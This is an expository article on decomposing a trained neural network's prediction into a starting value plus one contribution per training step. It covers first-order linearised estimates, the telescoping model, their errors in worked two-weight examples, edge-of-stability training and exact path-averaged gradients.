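# How a trained neural network's prediction can be split into contributions from each training step

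## How a training step changes a network's weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. Training sets the weights through a long series of small corrections, each based on a few examples of inputs with their correct outputs. Each correction also changes the network's output on any input, usually by a little. A trained network's prediction therefore equals its prediction before training plus the change from each correction, and anyone with a full record of the training run can calculate those changes one by one. Researchers have used this decomposition to compare neural networks with other learning methods and to study patterns in test error that had long seemed puzzling. It relies on a formula for the effect of a single correction, which uses little beyond the derivative and the chain rule.

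### The network and its loss

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines a neuron as a function that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. One common activation function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The neurons of a feedforward network are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

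The weights, with the biases counted among them, form one long list of numbers, the vector $\theta$. The network is a function $f_\theta(x)$ of the input $x$ and the weight vector $\theta$. Training changes $\theta$, which then stays fixed when the finished network is used on different inputs. The output here is a single number, which keeps the formulas short. A network with several outputs, such as a classifier with one output for each class, has one such function per output.

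Before training, the weights are random. For example, in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) draw each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and scale down the sums inside the network so that wide layers do not produce huge outputs. The more common practice is to shrink the variance of the weights instead. An untrained network gives an arbitrary output for every input, and two training runs that start with different random weights also start with different predictions.

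The training data consist of $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, the output that the network ought to give. A loss function $\ell$ turns the mismatch between prediction and label into a number. For squared loss that number is $\tfrac12(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i)^2$. Training aims to make the average loss small:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

### One step of stochastic gradient descent

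The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_\theta L$, is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight alone increases. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest, so gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction.

Computing the gradient of the average loss over the full training set requires a gradient for every example, and there may be millions. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses a small random subset, called a batch, at each step. Averaged over the random choice of batch, the batch gradient equals the full gradient, but any single batch gives a noisy estimate. A common variant shuffles the data, divides them into batches and uses each batch once before shuffling again. One pass through the data is called an epoch. With 1,000 examples and batches of 50, an epoch takes 20 steps.

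Let $\theta_{t-1}$ be the weights just before step $t$, and $B_t$ the batch for that step. Plain SGD then makes the update

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $|B_t|$ is the number of examples in the batch and $\eta_t$ is the step size, also known as the learning rate. The weight update itself, $\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}$, has the symbol $\Delta\theta_t$.

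The gradient describes the loss only near the current weights, so a large step can overshoot and leave the loss higher than before, while very small steps make training slow. Petersen and Zech show that with a constant step size and gradient noise that does not vanish, SGD keeps fluctuating around the minimum and never settles there, which is one reason practitioners reduce the step size as training proceeds. Because of this fluctuation, late steps may largely undo one another.

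### Two factors in the weight gradient

The weights affect the loss on an example only by way of the network's output on that example. The chain rule therefore splits the gradient into a product:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x_i),\,y_i\big)=g_{it}\,\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x_i),\qquad g_{it}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}\ \text{ at }\ f=f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x_i).$$

The factor $g_{it}$ is the loss gradient, a single number for each example. For squared loss, it is the prediction minus the label. It is negative when the prediction is too low, positive when it is too high, and zero when the example already fits. (Some texts, including Petersen and Zech's, leave out the ½ in the squared loss, so their gradient is twice as large.) Other losses weight errors differently. If the network outputs a probability $p$ for the correct class and the loss is $-\ln p$, the loss gradient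 is $-1/p$, which is $-10$ when $p$ is 0.1 and about $-1.1$ when $p$ is 0.9.

The other factor, $\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x_i)$, has as many entries as there are weights. It records how sensitive the output on $x_i$ is to each weight, and the label $y_i$ does not appear in it. At any one step, then, the labels of the batch enter only through the loss gradients. With the split in place the update reads

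$$\Delta\theta_t=-\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t} g_{it}\,\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x_i).$$

For example, suppose a network has one hidden ReLU neuron with input weight $u=1$ and output weight $v=0.5$, so that $f(x)=v\cdot\max(0,ux)$. The batch holds one example, with input 2 and label 3. The network predicts $0.5\times 2=1$, which is too low by 2. If the loss is half the squared error, its derivative with respect to the prediction is $-2$. When $ux$ is positive, the derivatives of the output with respect to $u$ and $v$ are $vx$ and $ux$, which equal 1 and 2 at the training input. With a step size of 0.05, the update is $-0.05\times(-2)\times(1,2)=(0.1,\,0.2)$. The new weights are $u=1.1$ and $v=0.7$, and the prediction on the training example rises from 1 to 1.54.

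### What the step does to a prediction elsewhere

The same step also changes the predictions on inputs outside the batch, because all predictions share the same weights. The query point is the input $x$ whose prediction we want to explain, whether or not it was in the training data. If the query point in the small network is $x=1$, the step changes its prediction from $0.5\times1=0.5$ to $0.7\times1.1=0.77$, an increase of 0.27.

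Calculus gives an estimate of this change that needs only the state of the network before the step and the weight update. For a function of one variable, the estimate follows the tangent line: the change in the function is roughly its derivative times the change in the variable. For a function of many variables, each variable contributes its own derivative times its own change, and the first-order Taylor approximation adds these up:

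$$f_{\theta_t}(x)-f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x)\;\approx\;\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x)\cdot\Delta\theta_t.$$

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and sums the results. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents derivatives this way, as linear maps from a small change in the parameters to a change in the output. In the example, the derivatives with respect to $u$ and $v$ at the query point are 0.5 and 1, so the estimated change is $0.5\times0.1+1\times0.2=0.25$. The true change is 0.27.

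The missing 0.02 comes from curvature. While the step is under way the derivatives themselves change, and the first-order estimate holds them at their starting values. *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (2026) gives the full expression for one step, with the correction written out:

$$f_{\theta_t}(x)-f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x)=\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x)\cdot\Delta\theta_t+\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta_t^{\top}H(x)\,\Delta\theta_t.$$

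Here $H(x)$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the output with respect to every pair of weights. Its entry for the pair $(u,v)$ measures how fast the sensitivity to $u$ changes as $v$ changes. The equation holds exactly if we evaluate $H$ at a suitable point between the old and new weights. In the example, the only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one, which equals $x$. The second-order term is therefore $0.1\times0.2\times1=0.02$, exactly the shortfall.

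Because the update appears twice in the second-order term, that term shrinks faster than the first-order estimate as steps get smaller. Halving the step size in the example to 0.025 halves the estimate to 0.125 and cuts the error to a quarter of its size, 0.005. This faster shrinking is the only justification for using the first-order estimate, which applies only if the steps are small enough for the network in question. The formula also assumes that the network is smooth, but a ReLU has a kink at zero. A step that moves a neuron's input across the kink adds an error that the second derivatives do not capture.

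The Hessian in this formula is that of the network's output, not the loss. If the output is a linear function of the weights, its Hessian is zero, so the first-order estimate of the change in the prediction is exact for a step of any size. Squared loss is still curved in this case, and a large step can overshoot its minimum.

Real updates are not always small enough for an estimate based on the starting weights to be accurate. *Training, learning and inference* (2026) started from the state before an update and applied the update at fractions of its size, from one eighth to the whole. Some responses grew nearly in proportion to the fraction, while others levelled off, accelerated, turned back or changed sign. Neither first-order nor second-order formulas calculated at the starting weights reliably predicted the full update's effect. Anyone using such an estimate therefore has to check it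 against the actual change for their network and step size.

### From a path of weights to a path of predictions

Training is usually described as a path through weight space. The weights start at a random point $\theta_0$, each step moves them, and after $T$ steps they arrive at $\theta_T$. For a network with a million weights, the path has a million dimensions, and its individual coordinates are hard to interpret. Petersen and Zech point out that different weights can give the same function, so the position alone does not identify what the network has learned.

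At a query point $x$, the same run produces a sequence of single numbers, from $f_{\theta_0}(x)$ and $f_{\theta_1}(x)$ through to the final prediction $f_{\theta_T}(x)$, which is much simpler to follow than the path of the weights. In the small network, the first step changed the prediction from 0.5 to 0.77. The query point needs no label, because only the training examples' labels affect its prediction. Jacot and colleagues note that common losses such as squared loss are convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima) as functions of the predictions, even though they are in general far from convex as functions of the weights.

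An account of how predictions change during training must also track the weights, because two networks that give the same output on every input can still respond differently to the next step. Suppose the small network had started from $u=2$ and $v=0.25$ instead of $u=1$ and $v=0.5$. The product of the two weights is the same, so the network gives the same output on every input, but that output is twice as sensitive to $v$. The same training example with the same step size of 0.05 moves the weights to $u=2.05$ and $v=0.65$, and the prediction at $x=1$ rises by about 0.83 instead of 0.27.

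### Origins of the idea

The practice of tracking predictions instead of coefficients began outside neural networks. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, treated the prediction function's value at each point as if it were a parameter and built the solution as an initial guess plus a series of increments, an approach he developed into gradient boosting. In 2018 Jacot and colleagues described neural network training in function space using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far a step on one example moves the prediction at another. They proved that this kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, let the kernel vary and accumulated its effect along the whole path of the weights, in the limit of infinitely small steps. Jeffares, Curth and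 van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, kept the steps at their actual size, added up the first-order estimates over real training runs, and used the sum as a tool for experiments. Their networks were small, partly because the method needs the gradient of the output for every training and test example at every step. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) and *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) build on the one-step estimate alone to analyse how fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, changes the outputs of language models.

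## Writing the final prediction as a starting value plus one term per step

The exact contribution of step $t$ is the actual change in the prediction at the query point $x$ between the weights before the step and the weights after it:

$$\Delta f_t(x)=f_{\theta_t}(x)-f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x).$$

The final prediction equals the initial one plus all of these changes:

$$f_{\theta_T}(x)=f_{\theta_0}(x)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta f_t(x).$$

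Jeffares and colleagues start from this identity. It contains no approximation, and it holds for every architecture, loss, step size and training algorithm. With three steps, and with $f_t$ short for the prediction after step $t$, the right-hand side is

$$f_0+(f_1-f_0)+(f_2-f_1)+(f_3-f_2).$$

Each of $f_0$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only $f_3$ remains. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum because it collapses like a hand-held telescope.

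Because of the same cancellation, the identity holds for any sequence of models, even if the intermediate ones don't come from training or aren't neural networks. For example, if the predictions are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the two contributions are 0.2 and 0.2. If an unrelated model that predicts 7 replaces the middle one, the contributions become 6.5 and −6.1, which still add up to 0.4. The identity alone therefore can't explain why this particular network ended at 0.9.

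The sum can start at any point in training. If a trained model is trained further on new data, the starting value can be its prediction before the further training. Neighbouring terms can also be merged. The exact contributions of all the steps in an epoch add up to the change in the prediction over that epoch, which can be computed from the weights saved at its start and end.

### Replacing each change by its estimate

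The sum gains content when the first-order estimate from the previous section takes the place of each exact change. The linearised contribution of step $t$, $\Delta\tilde f_t(x)$, is that estimate: the prediction's gradient before the step multiplied by the weight update. The telescoping model is the initial prediction plus all the linearised contributions:

$$\tilde f_{\theta_T}(x)=f_{\theta_0}(x)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x)\cdot\Delta\theta_t.$$

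The two parts of each term, the gradient at the query point and the weight update, can be examined separately. In plain SGD, the update depends on the step size, the loss gradients and the weight gradients on the batch. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a sum of the same general form and further splits each step's contribution among individual weights and training examples.

The replacement also doesn't work for an arbitrary sequence of models, because the estimates will be poor unless neighbouring models share an architecture and are close together in weight space. The sum becomes more informative, but it no longer exactly equals the final prediction.

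### A worked example with two weights

The smallest network that shows all of this is $f(x)=u\cdot v\cdot x$, which has two layers, one neuron in each, and no activation function. Theorists use such networks as minimal models of training. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) builds on a deeper version with one neuron per layer, and *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (2023) analyses the two-layer case, including runs with an input of length 1 and a label of 2. The output is linear in $x$ but not in the weights, because the network multiplies them together. The first-order estimate therefore has an error, and there are no ReLU kinks to complicate it.

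Let the weights start at $u=1$ and $v=0.5$. The only training example is $x=1$ with label $y=2$. The loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.1. The query point is also $x=1$, so the initial prediction is 0.5.

In the first step the loss gradient is $0.5-2=-1.5$. The derivatives of the prediction with respect to $u$ and $v$ are $v=0.5$ and $u=1$. The update is therefore

$$\Delta\theta_1=-0.1\times(-1.5)\times(0.5,\,1)=(0.075,\,0.15),$$

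which gives $u=1.075$ and $v=0.65$. The new prediction is $1.075\times0.65=0.69875$, so the exact contribution is 0.19875. The linearised contribution is $0.5\times0.075+1\times0.15=0.1875$.

The second step starts from the new weights, where the loss gradient is $-1.30125$ and the derivatives are 0.65 and 1.075, so the update is about $(0.08458,\,0.13988)$. The prediction rises to about 0.91594. The linearised contribution, using the new derivatives, is $0.65\times0.08458+1.075\times0.13988\approx0.20535$.

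| | Before training | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 1 | 1.075 | 1.15958 |
| $v$ | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.78988 |
| Prediction at $x=1$ | 0.5 | 0.69875 | 0.91594 |
| Exact contribution of the step | | 0.19875 | 0.21719 |
| Linearised contribution of the step | | 0.1875 | 0.20535 |
| Telescoping model | 0.5 | 0.6875 | 0.89285 |

After two steps the telescoping model gives about 0.89285, which is 0.02308 too low. More than half of the final prediction is the starting value of 0.5, which came from the initial weights and doesn't depend on the data.

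The error of each step has a simple form. If a step changes $u$ by $a$ and $v$ by $b$, the new product is

$$(u+a)(v+b)=uv+(va+ub)+ab.$$

The bracket in the middle of the right-hand side is the linearised contribution, which omits $ab$. In the first step, $ab=0.075\times0.15=0.01125$, and in the second it is about $0.08458\times0.13988\approx0.01183$. These two values add up to the whole shortfall.

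Substituting the gradient updates for $a$ and $b$ shows that the error of a step here equals $(\eta g)^2 f$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $g$ the loss gradient and $f$ the prediction before the step. The second error is slightly larger than the first, even though the network fits better by then, because $f$ grew by 40 per cent while $(\eta g)^2$ fell by only a quarter. As the prediction approaches the label, $g$ and the errors go to zero.

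Other query points need no new calculation in this network. At $x=3$, which is not in the training data, every prediction, contribution and error is three times as large.

### A single linearisation for the whole run

A cruder method uses the gradient at the initial weights for the whole of training. The single linearisation multiplies that gradient by the total change in the weights:

$$f^{\text{lin}}_{\theta_T}(x)=f_{\theta_0}(x)+\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta_T-\theta_0).$$

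In the example it gives $0.5+0.5\times0.15958+1\times0.28988\approx0.86968$. The shortfall is 0.04626, about twice that of the telescoping model.

The total weight change is the sum of the updates, so the single linearisation also splits into one term per step. Its first term is also 0.1875, but its second is about 0.1822 instead of 0.2054, because it uses the initial derivatives, 0.5 and 1, rather than their values after the first step, 0.65 and 1.075. The two approximations use the same updates and differ only in the gradients that multiply them.

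The single linearisation is easily confused with a linearised model that is trained on its own. Petersen and Zech distinguish the two by giving the linearised model its own weights, which change in response to its own errors. In the example, such a model would go from 0.5 to 0.6875 and then to about 0.85156. It ends further from the real network than the single linearisation, which benefits from using the weights that the real network reached. *Taylorized Training* (2020) compared such separately trained models with full training of a four-layer convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. The linearised model had trouble getting past the initial phase of training, while versions that kept second-, third- and fourth-order terms followed the real network progressively better.

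### How the errors add up over many steps

Let step $t$ change $u$ by $a_t$ and $v$ by $b_t$. At the query point $x=1$, the two approximations then fall short by

$$\text{telescoping: }\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_tb_t,\qquad \text{single linearisation: }\Big(\sum_{s=1}^{T}a_s\Big)\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}b_t\Big).$$

Multiplying out the second expression gives $T^2$ products, one for every pair of steps. Only the $T$ products that pair a step with itself appear in the first expression. The others describe how changing one weight at one step alters the effect of changing the other weight at a different step. The telescoping model includes these interactions because it recalculates the gradient before every step.

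If every step makes the same changes $a$ and $b$, the telescoping error is $Tab$ and the error of the single linearisation is $T^2ab$. With 100 steps, $a=0.01$, $b=0.02$ and the same starting weights as before, the prediction rises from 0.5 to 5. The telescoping model gives 4.98, while the single linearisation gives 3. Real gradient steps are not equal, and in this network they shrink as the fit improves, so the two formulas describe how the errors grow while the steps stay similar in size.

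Someone without enough compute for a gradient at every step could recalculate it once every $m$ steps and multiply it by the weight change over the whole block. With equal steps, each of the $T/m$ blocks has an error of $m^2ab$, for a total of $Tm\,ab$. In the example just given, recalculating every ten steps would leave an error of 0.2, which is ten times the full telescoping model's error and a tenth of the single linearisation's.

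The single linearisation can still be more accurate than the telescoping model. Suppose that one step changes the weights by $(a,b)$ and the next returns them to their starting values. The single linearisation correctly gives no change, but the telescoping model misses $ab$ on each step, so its total error is $2ab$. This matters for SGD because the weights can keep fluctuating late in training with little net change. The telescoping error can grow with every step, while the error of the single linearisation depends on how far the weights end up from the start.

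The same distinction holds for smooth networks in general. Petersen and Zech assume that the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the weights move, and show that the error of the single linearisation is then at most $L\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|^2$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector. If the $T$ steps have similar lengths and a consistent direction, the total distance is proportional to $T$ and the bound to $T^2$. The same reasoning bounds the error of each separate step by $L\|\Delta\theta_t\|^2$, so the telescoping error is at most the sum of these bounds.

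### Smaller steps and the total error

Reducing the step size makes each linearised contribution more accurate, but training then needs more steps to get equally far. To see which effect wins, keep the product of step size and number of steps fixed at $\tau$, so that $T=\tau/\eta$. Suppose that along the whole path the gradient of the batch loss is never longer than $G$. A step then moves the weights by at most $\eta G$, and its error is at most $L\eta^2G^2$. The total is at most

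$$\frac{\tau}{\eta}\times L\eta^2G^2=\tau LG^2\,\eta.$$

Halving the step size cuts the error per step to about a quarter but doubles the number of steps, so the total error roughly halves. The halving is approximate because the path also changes slightly with the step size.

The two-weight network follows this pattern closely. The table compares three runs that start from the same weights and have the same total $\tau=0.2$.

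| Run | Final prediction | Telescoping model | Its error | Single linearisation | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step of 0.2 | 0.9200 | 0.8750 | 0.0450 | 0.8750 | 0.0450 |
| 2 steps of 0.1 | 0.9159 | 0.8929 | 0.0231 | 0.8697 | 0.0463 |
| 4 steps of 0.05 | 0.9128 | 0.9012 | 0.0116 | 0.8664 | 0.0464 |

With one step, the two approximations are identical. After that, each halving of the step size roughly halves the telescoping error. The error of the single linearisation hardly changes, because the weights still move about the same distance from the start.

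The argument also relies on an error at one step not causing errors at later steps. Each term of the telescoping model uses the gradient at weights the network actually had during training, so a poor estimate at step 10 does not affect the estimate at step 11. By contrast, when a computer solves a differential equation step by step, an error in one step gives the next step the wrong starting point. The total error of the telescoping model is the sum of the errors at each step, which may partly cancel if their signs differ.

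In *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) tested this scaling on a small network with a smooth activation function, tanh. They trained it on 20 points from a combination of two sine waves, with step sizes from 0.1 down to 0.005 and the product of step size and number of steps fixed at 2. The error left by a first-order sum along the path shrank in proportion to the step size. With random batches, the median error over 20 runs also grew about linearly with the step size. Their sum averages the values at both ends of each step, whereas the telescoping model uses only the gradient at the start, so the experiment supports the scaling but does not measure the telescoping error.

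The assumptions of Guo and colleagues and the bound above both exclude ReLU networks. A step that moves a neuron across its kink can have an error proportional to the step size instead of the square of the step size. If the path crosses a fixed number of kinks, the errors from those crossings still halve when the step size halves. But the argument doesn't limit the number of crossings, and a wide network has many neurons that can cross. How small the steps must be in practice therefore has to be measured.

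### An account of a finished run

Each term of the telescoping model needs the gradient at weights the real network reached and an update the real training algorithm made, so we can't calculate the term for step 500 without first running the 499 steps before it. Once training ends, evaluating the network once gives the exact final prediction, 0.91594. The telescoping model only approximates this, at 0.89285, so it is useful for its separate terms rather than their total. Jeffares and colleagues accordingly offer it as a tool for analysis, not as another way to train a network.

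Nor can it predict a run in advance. The two-weight network is an exception, because it is simple enough for a shortcut. *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* shows that two numbers determine the whole course of its predictions. For the training example here, these are the prediction error $r=f-y$ and the sum of squares $\lambda=u^2+v^2$, which change at each step according to

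$$f\;\to\;f-\eta r\lambda+\eta^2r^2f,\qquad \lambda\;\to\;\lambda-4\eta rf+\eta^2r^2\lambda.$$

In the first equation, $-\eta r\lambda$ is the linearised contribution and $\eta^2r^2f$ is its error. Starting from $f=0.5$ and $\lambda=1.25$, one step gives $f=0.69875$ and $\lambda=1.578125$, and we could compute later steps the same way without using the weights. We need the second equation because the sensitivity $\lambda$ changes along with the prediction. In a large network, the gradients at all the training inputs and at the query point change together, and in general we can only find out how by running the training.

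The initial network and the training data are enough to calculate the whole training course of a linearised model trained on its own, because its gradients never change. This forecast is accurate only where the real network's gradients also stay nearly constant, as they do in some very wide networks. The telescoping model works even when the gradients change, but it requires the record of the training run.

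If the query points are known beforehand, the linearised contributions can be calculated during training, which requires an extra gradient per query point at every step. Query points chosen later require either repeating the run with the same initial weights and batches or having saved the weights at every step. For a network with a million weights at four bytes each, saving the weights for 10,000 steps takes 40 gigabytes.

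## How accurate the linearised sum is and how it can be made exact

After two steps, the telescoping model of the two-weight network was 0.023 too low. Real networks train for thousands of steps, and the constants in the error bounds are hard to determine for them, so Jeffares and colleagues measured the error in a full training run.

The experiments used a three-layer ReLU network, 200 neurons wide, with a single output. It learned to tell 3s from 5s using 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The loss was squared error, each batch held 200 images, and training lasted 5,000 steps. Besides plain SGD, the experiments tested four variants: SGD with momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into later ones; SGD with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step; SGD with a sigmoid function that squeezes the output between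 0 and 1; and AdamW, which combines momentum and weight decay with a separate scaling for each weight. Each variant ran with four random seeds.

At each point in training they compared the real network with its telescoping model on 1,000 test images and took the average size of the difference:

$$\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{test}}\big|f_{\theta_t}(x)-\tilde f_{\theta_t}(x)\big|.$$

With small step sizes this error stayed negligible, while the single linearisation's error was orders of magnitude larger in all five variants. The telescoping model's accuracy on test images also looked the same as the real network's, but the single linearisation's accuracy differed substantially from it later in training.

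Matching accuracy is the weaker of the two results, since a prediction can be well off and still fall on the right side of the class boundary. The average error is a stricter test, but it measures the running total, while most uses of the decomposition rely on the separate terms. If the total is off by at most 0.001 before and after a step, the contribution of that step is off by at most 0.002. That error is small compared with a prediction near 1, but a typical contribution in a run of 5,000 steps may be even smaller. The average over 1,000 images can also be low even if the approximation is poor for a few of them. The test is therefore good evidence that the sum tracks a small network on an easy task, but weaker evidence that the contribution of any particular step is accurate.

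### Step sizes that keep the estimate accurate

The step size affected the error most, because it sets the length of the weight update. The optimiser also mattered. Adam and AdamW divide each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so weights with small gradients move about as far as the others. If each of 50,000 weights moves by about 0.001, the whole update has length $0.001\times\sqrt{50{,}000}\approx0.22$, however small the gradient is. Consistent with this, Jeffares and colleagues found that AdamW needs a smaller step size than SGD for the same accuracy.

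The need for small steps affected a later experiment in which Jeffares and colleagues replicated grokking on MNIST. The original experiment used AdamW with a step size of 0.001 and unusually large initial weights. These weights made the approximation unstable early in training, so Jeffares and colleagues had to reduce the step size to 0.0001 and raise it gradually to that value over the first 100 batches. With the smaller step size, the network took longer to fit the training data perfectly, so the delay before test performance improved looked less extreme. An analysis that needs small steps may therefore describe a somewhat different training run from the one it was meant to explain.

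You can't tell from the step size alone whether a step is small. In another grokking experiment, on a polynomial regression task, the same researchers kept the original step size of 500. That network's output is an average over 500 hidden neurons, so the gradients for each neuron's weights contain a factor of 1/500, which cancels the step size. The accuracy of the linearised sum depends on how much the gradient at the query point changes as the weights move from their old values to their new ones, so strong curvature does not reduce accuracy if it is in directions in which the weights don't move.

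### Estimates with the wrong sign

A large enough step can give a linearised contribution whose sign is wrong. Wang (2026), in *Unified Dynamics of Training, Learning, and Inference in Neural Networks*, gives an example with a product of two weights, which is the prediction of the two-weight network at $x=1$. Both weights start at 1, and the network counts as correct if the product exceeds 0.99. Training on a different task then changes the weights by $(0.30,\,-0.25)$. The linearised contribution is

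$$1\times0.30+1\times(-0.25)=+0.05,$$

but the new product is $1.30\times0.75=0.975$, so the exact contribution is $-0.025$. According to the estimate, the prediction moves further above the threshold, to 1.05. In fact it falls below it.

The two first-order parts nearly cancel here, so their sum is smaller in magnitude than the product of the two weight changes, $-0.075$. The linearised sum is therefore especially unreliable for a long update whose effects mostly cancel at the query point. Shorter steps along the same line reduce the error. Ten equal steps, with the gradient recalculated before each, give a telescoping total of $-0.0175$, which has the right sign and is 0.0075 from the true value.

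The previous section's bound on the error of one step can help detect such cases. Its sharper form is $\tfrac12L\|\Delta\theta_t\|^2$, where $L$ again limits how fast the gradient changes. For a product of two weights $L$ is 1, so the bound in the example is $\tfrac12(0.30^2+0.25^2)\approx0.0763$, barely above the actual error of 0.075. The estimated prediction is only 0.06 above the threshold, so the bound cannot establish whether the network is still correct. It could if the estimate were more than 0.0763 above the threshold.

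Wang also counted how often updates from real training runs behave this way. As in *Training, learning and inference*, the experiments applied each update at increasing fractions of its full size. They covered six kinds of network and tracked a score for each target. For the classifiers, this was the output for the correct class minus the highest output for any other class. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, 32 per cent of 1,536 responses were clearly out of proportion to the size of the update, and 143 changed sign as the update grew. In a small language model, 103 of 15,264 responses changed sign. In a graph network, 8 per cent of responses were clearly nonlinear, compared with 47 per cent in a network with all-or-nothing "spiking" neurons, although each system had its own threshold for counting them. Part of the nonlinearity may come from the score, which has a kink wherever the highest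 output among the incorrect classes switches from one class to another.

Errors of this kind often don't alter the predicted class. Wang used estimates made before each update to predict which targets the network would get right afterwards, and averaged the success rate over four outcomes: still right, still wrong, newly right and newly wrong. Always predicting "no change" scores 50 per cent. First-order estimates scored 84 per cent for the language model and 98 per cent for ResNet-18. Adding second-order terms raised the language model's score to 91 per cent and hardly changed ResNet-18's. Both versions scored 60 per cent for the spiking network, as one might expect, because the method relies on derivatives and spiking neurons switch abruptly. A first-order estimate can therefore be a poor measure of how much a step contributed even when it is good enough to predict a change of class.

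### Training at the edge of stability

Small steps are also less common in practice than the theory of gradient descent might suggest. Near a minimum of the loss, consider a single direction in which the loss has curvature $\lambda$, meaning that its second derivative is $\lambda$. If the distance from the minimum is $e$, the slope is $\lambda e$, and one step of gradient descent changes the distance to

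$$e-\eta\lambda e=(1-\eta\lambda)\,e.$$

The distance between the weights and the minimum shrinks only if $\eta\lambda$ is below 2. Between 1 and 2, the weights jump to the other side of the minimum at every step but still get closer to it. Above 2, the jumps grow. Momentum raises the limit, which is 3.8 for the common setting where each step keeps nine tenths of the previous update.

In 2021 Cohen and colleagues reported that gradient descent with the full training set typically operates at this limit, which they named the edge of stability. The curvature in the steepest direction rises during training to about $2/\eta$ and then stays near that value. The weights bounce back and forth across a narrow valley while the loss still falls over longer periods. A smaller step size may not prevent this, because the curvature can then rise further, to the new limit.

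The error in each linearised contribution depends on the curvature of the output, not the loss, so the bouncing does not by itself make the contributions inaccurate. But successive contributions have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so a small error in each becomes a large error in the net change.

The two-weight network shows this with label 2, a step size of 0.4 and weights for which $uv=2.1$ and $u^2+v^2=5$. Near the fit, the largest curvature of the loss is about $u^2+v^2$, so $\eta\lambda$ is about 2. The next two steps contribute as follows.

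| | First step | Second step | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact contribution | −0.1966 | +0.1834 | −0.0132 |
| Linearised contribution | −0.2000 | +0.1806 | −0.0194 |

Each estimate is within 2 per cent of the exact value, but the estimated net change is too large by almost half. In this network, each step's error always has the same sign as the prediction, so the errors add up while the contributions cancel.

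Explanations based on infinitely small steps also miss the bouncing, because a path of such steps follows the floor of the valley. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) replaces that path with a smooth one that follows the time-averaged position of the bouncing weights, and it accurately predicted long training runs. But computing this path is feasible only for small networks and datasets. The path also becomes less accurate as the step size grows, works better for squared loss than for cross-entropy (the logarithmic loss common in classification), and may fail for networks with ReLUs. The telescoping model needs no such correction, because it uses the weights that training actually visited. When contributions alternate, though, it makes sense to add them up over a block of steps before interpreting them, because a single step's contribution may mostly reflect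 which side of the valley the weights were on.

### Averaging the gradient along each step

In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) removed the error of the linearised contribution by replacing the query point's gradient at the start of the step with its average over the whole step. They derived this correction to express trained classifiers as kernel machines, which predict by comparing an input with the training examples.

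Picture the weights moving in a straight line from $\theta_{t-1}$ to $\theta_t$, with $s$ running from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. At each point on the line, the prediction changes at a rate equal to the gradient there times the weight update. Adding up these rates gives the exact contribution:

$$\Delta f_t(x)=\overline{\nabla f}_t(x)\cdot\Delta\theta_t,\qquad \overline{\nabla f}_t(x)=\int_0^1\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_{t-1}+s\,\Delta\theta_t}(x)\,ds.$$

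In the first step of the earlier two-weight example, the weights moved from $(1,\,0.5)$ to $(1.075,\,0.65)$. Halfway along the line they are $(1.0375,\,0.575)$, so the derivatives of the prediction with respect to $u$ and $v$ are 0.575 and 1.0375. Multiplied by the update, they give

$$0.575\times0.075+1.0375\times0.15=0.19875,$$

which is the exact contribution, whereas the gradient at the start gave 0.1875. The midpoint is enough here because the gradient of a product of two weights changes at a constant rate along the line, so its midpoint value equals its average. In Wang's example the midpoint gradient gives $0.875\times0.30-1.15\times0.25=-0.025$, which has the right sign and size.

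For plain SGD, substituting the formula for the update splits the exact contribution among the examples in the batch:

$$\Delta f_t(x)=-\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t}g_{it}\;\overline{\nabla f}_t(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_{t-1}}(x_i).$$

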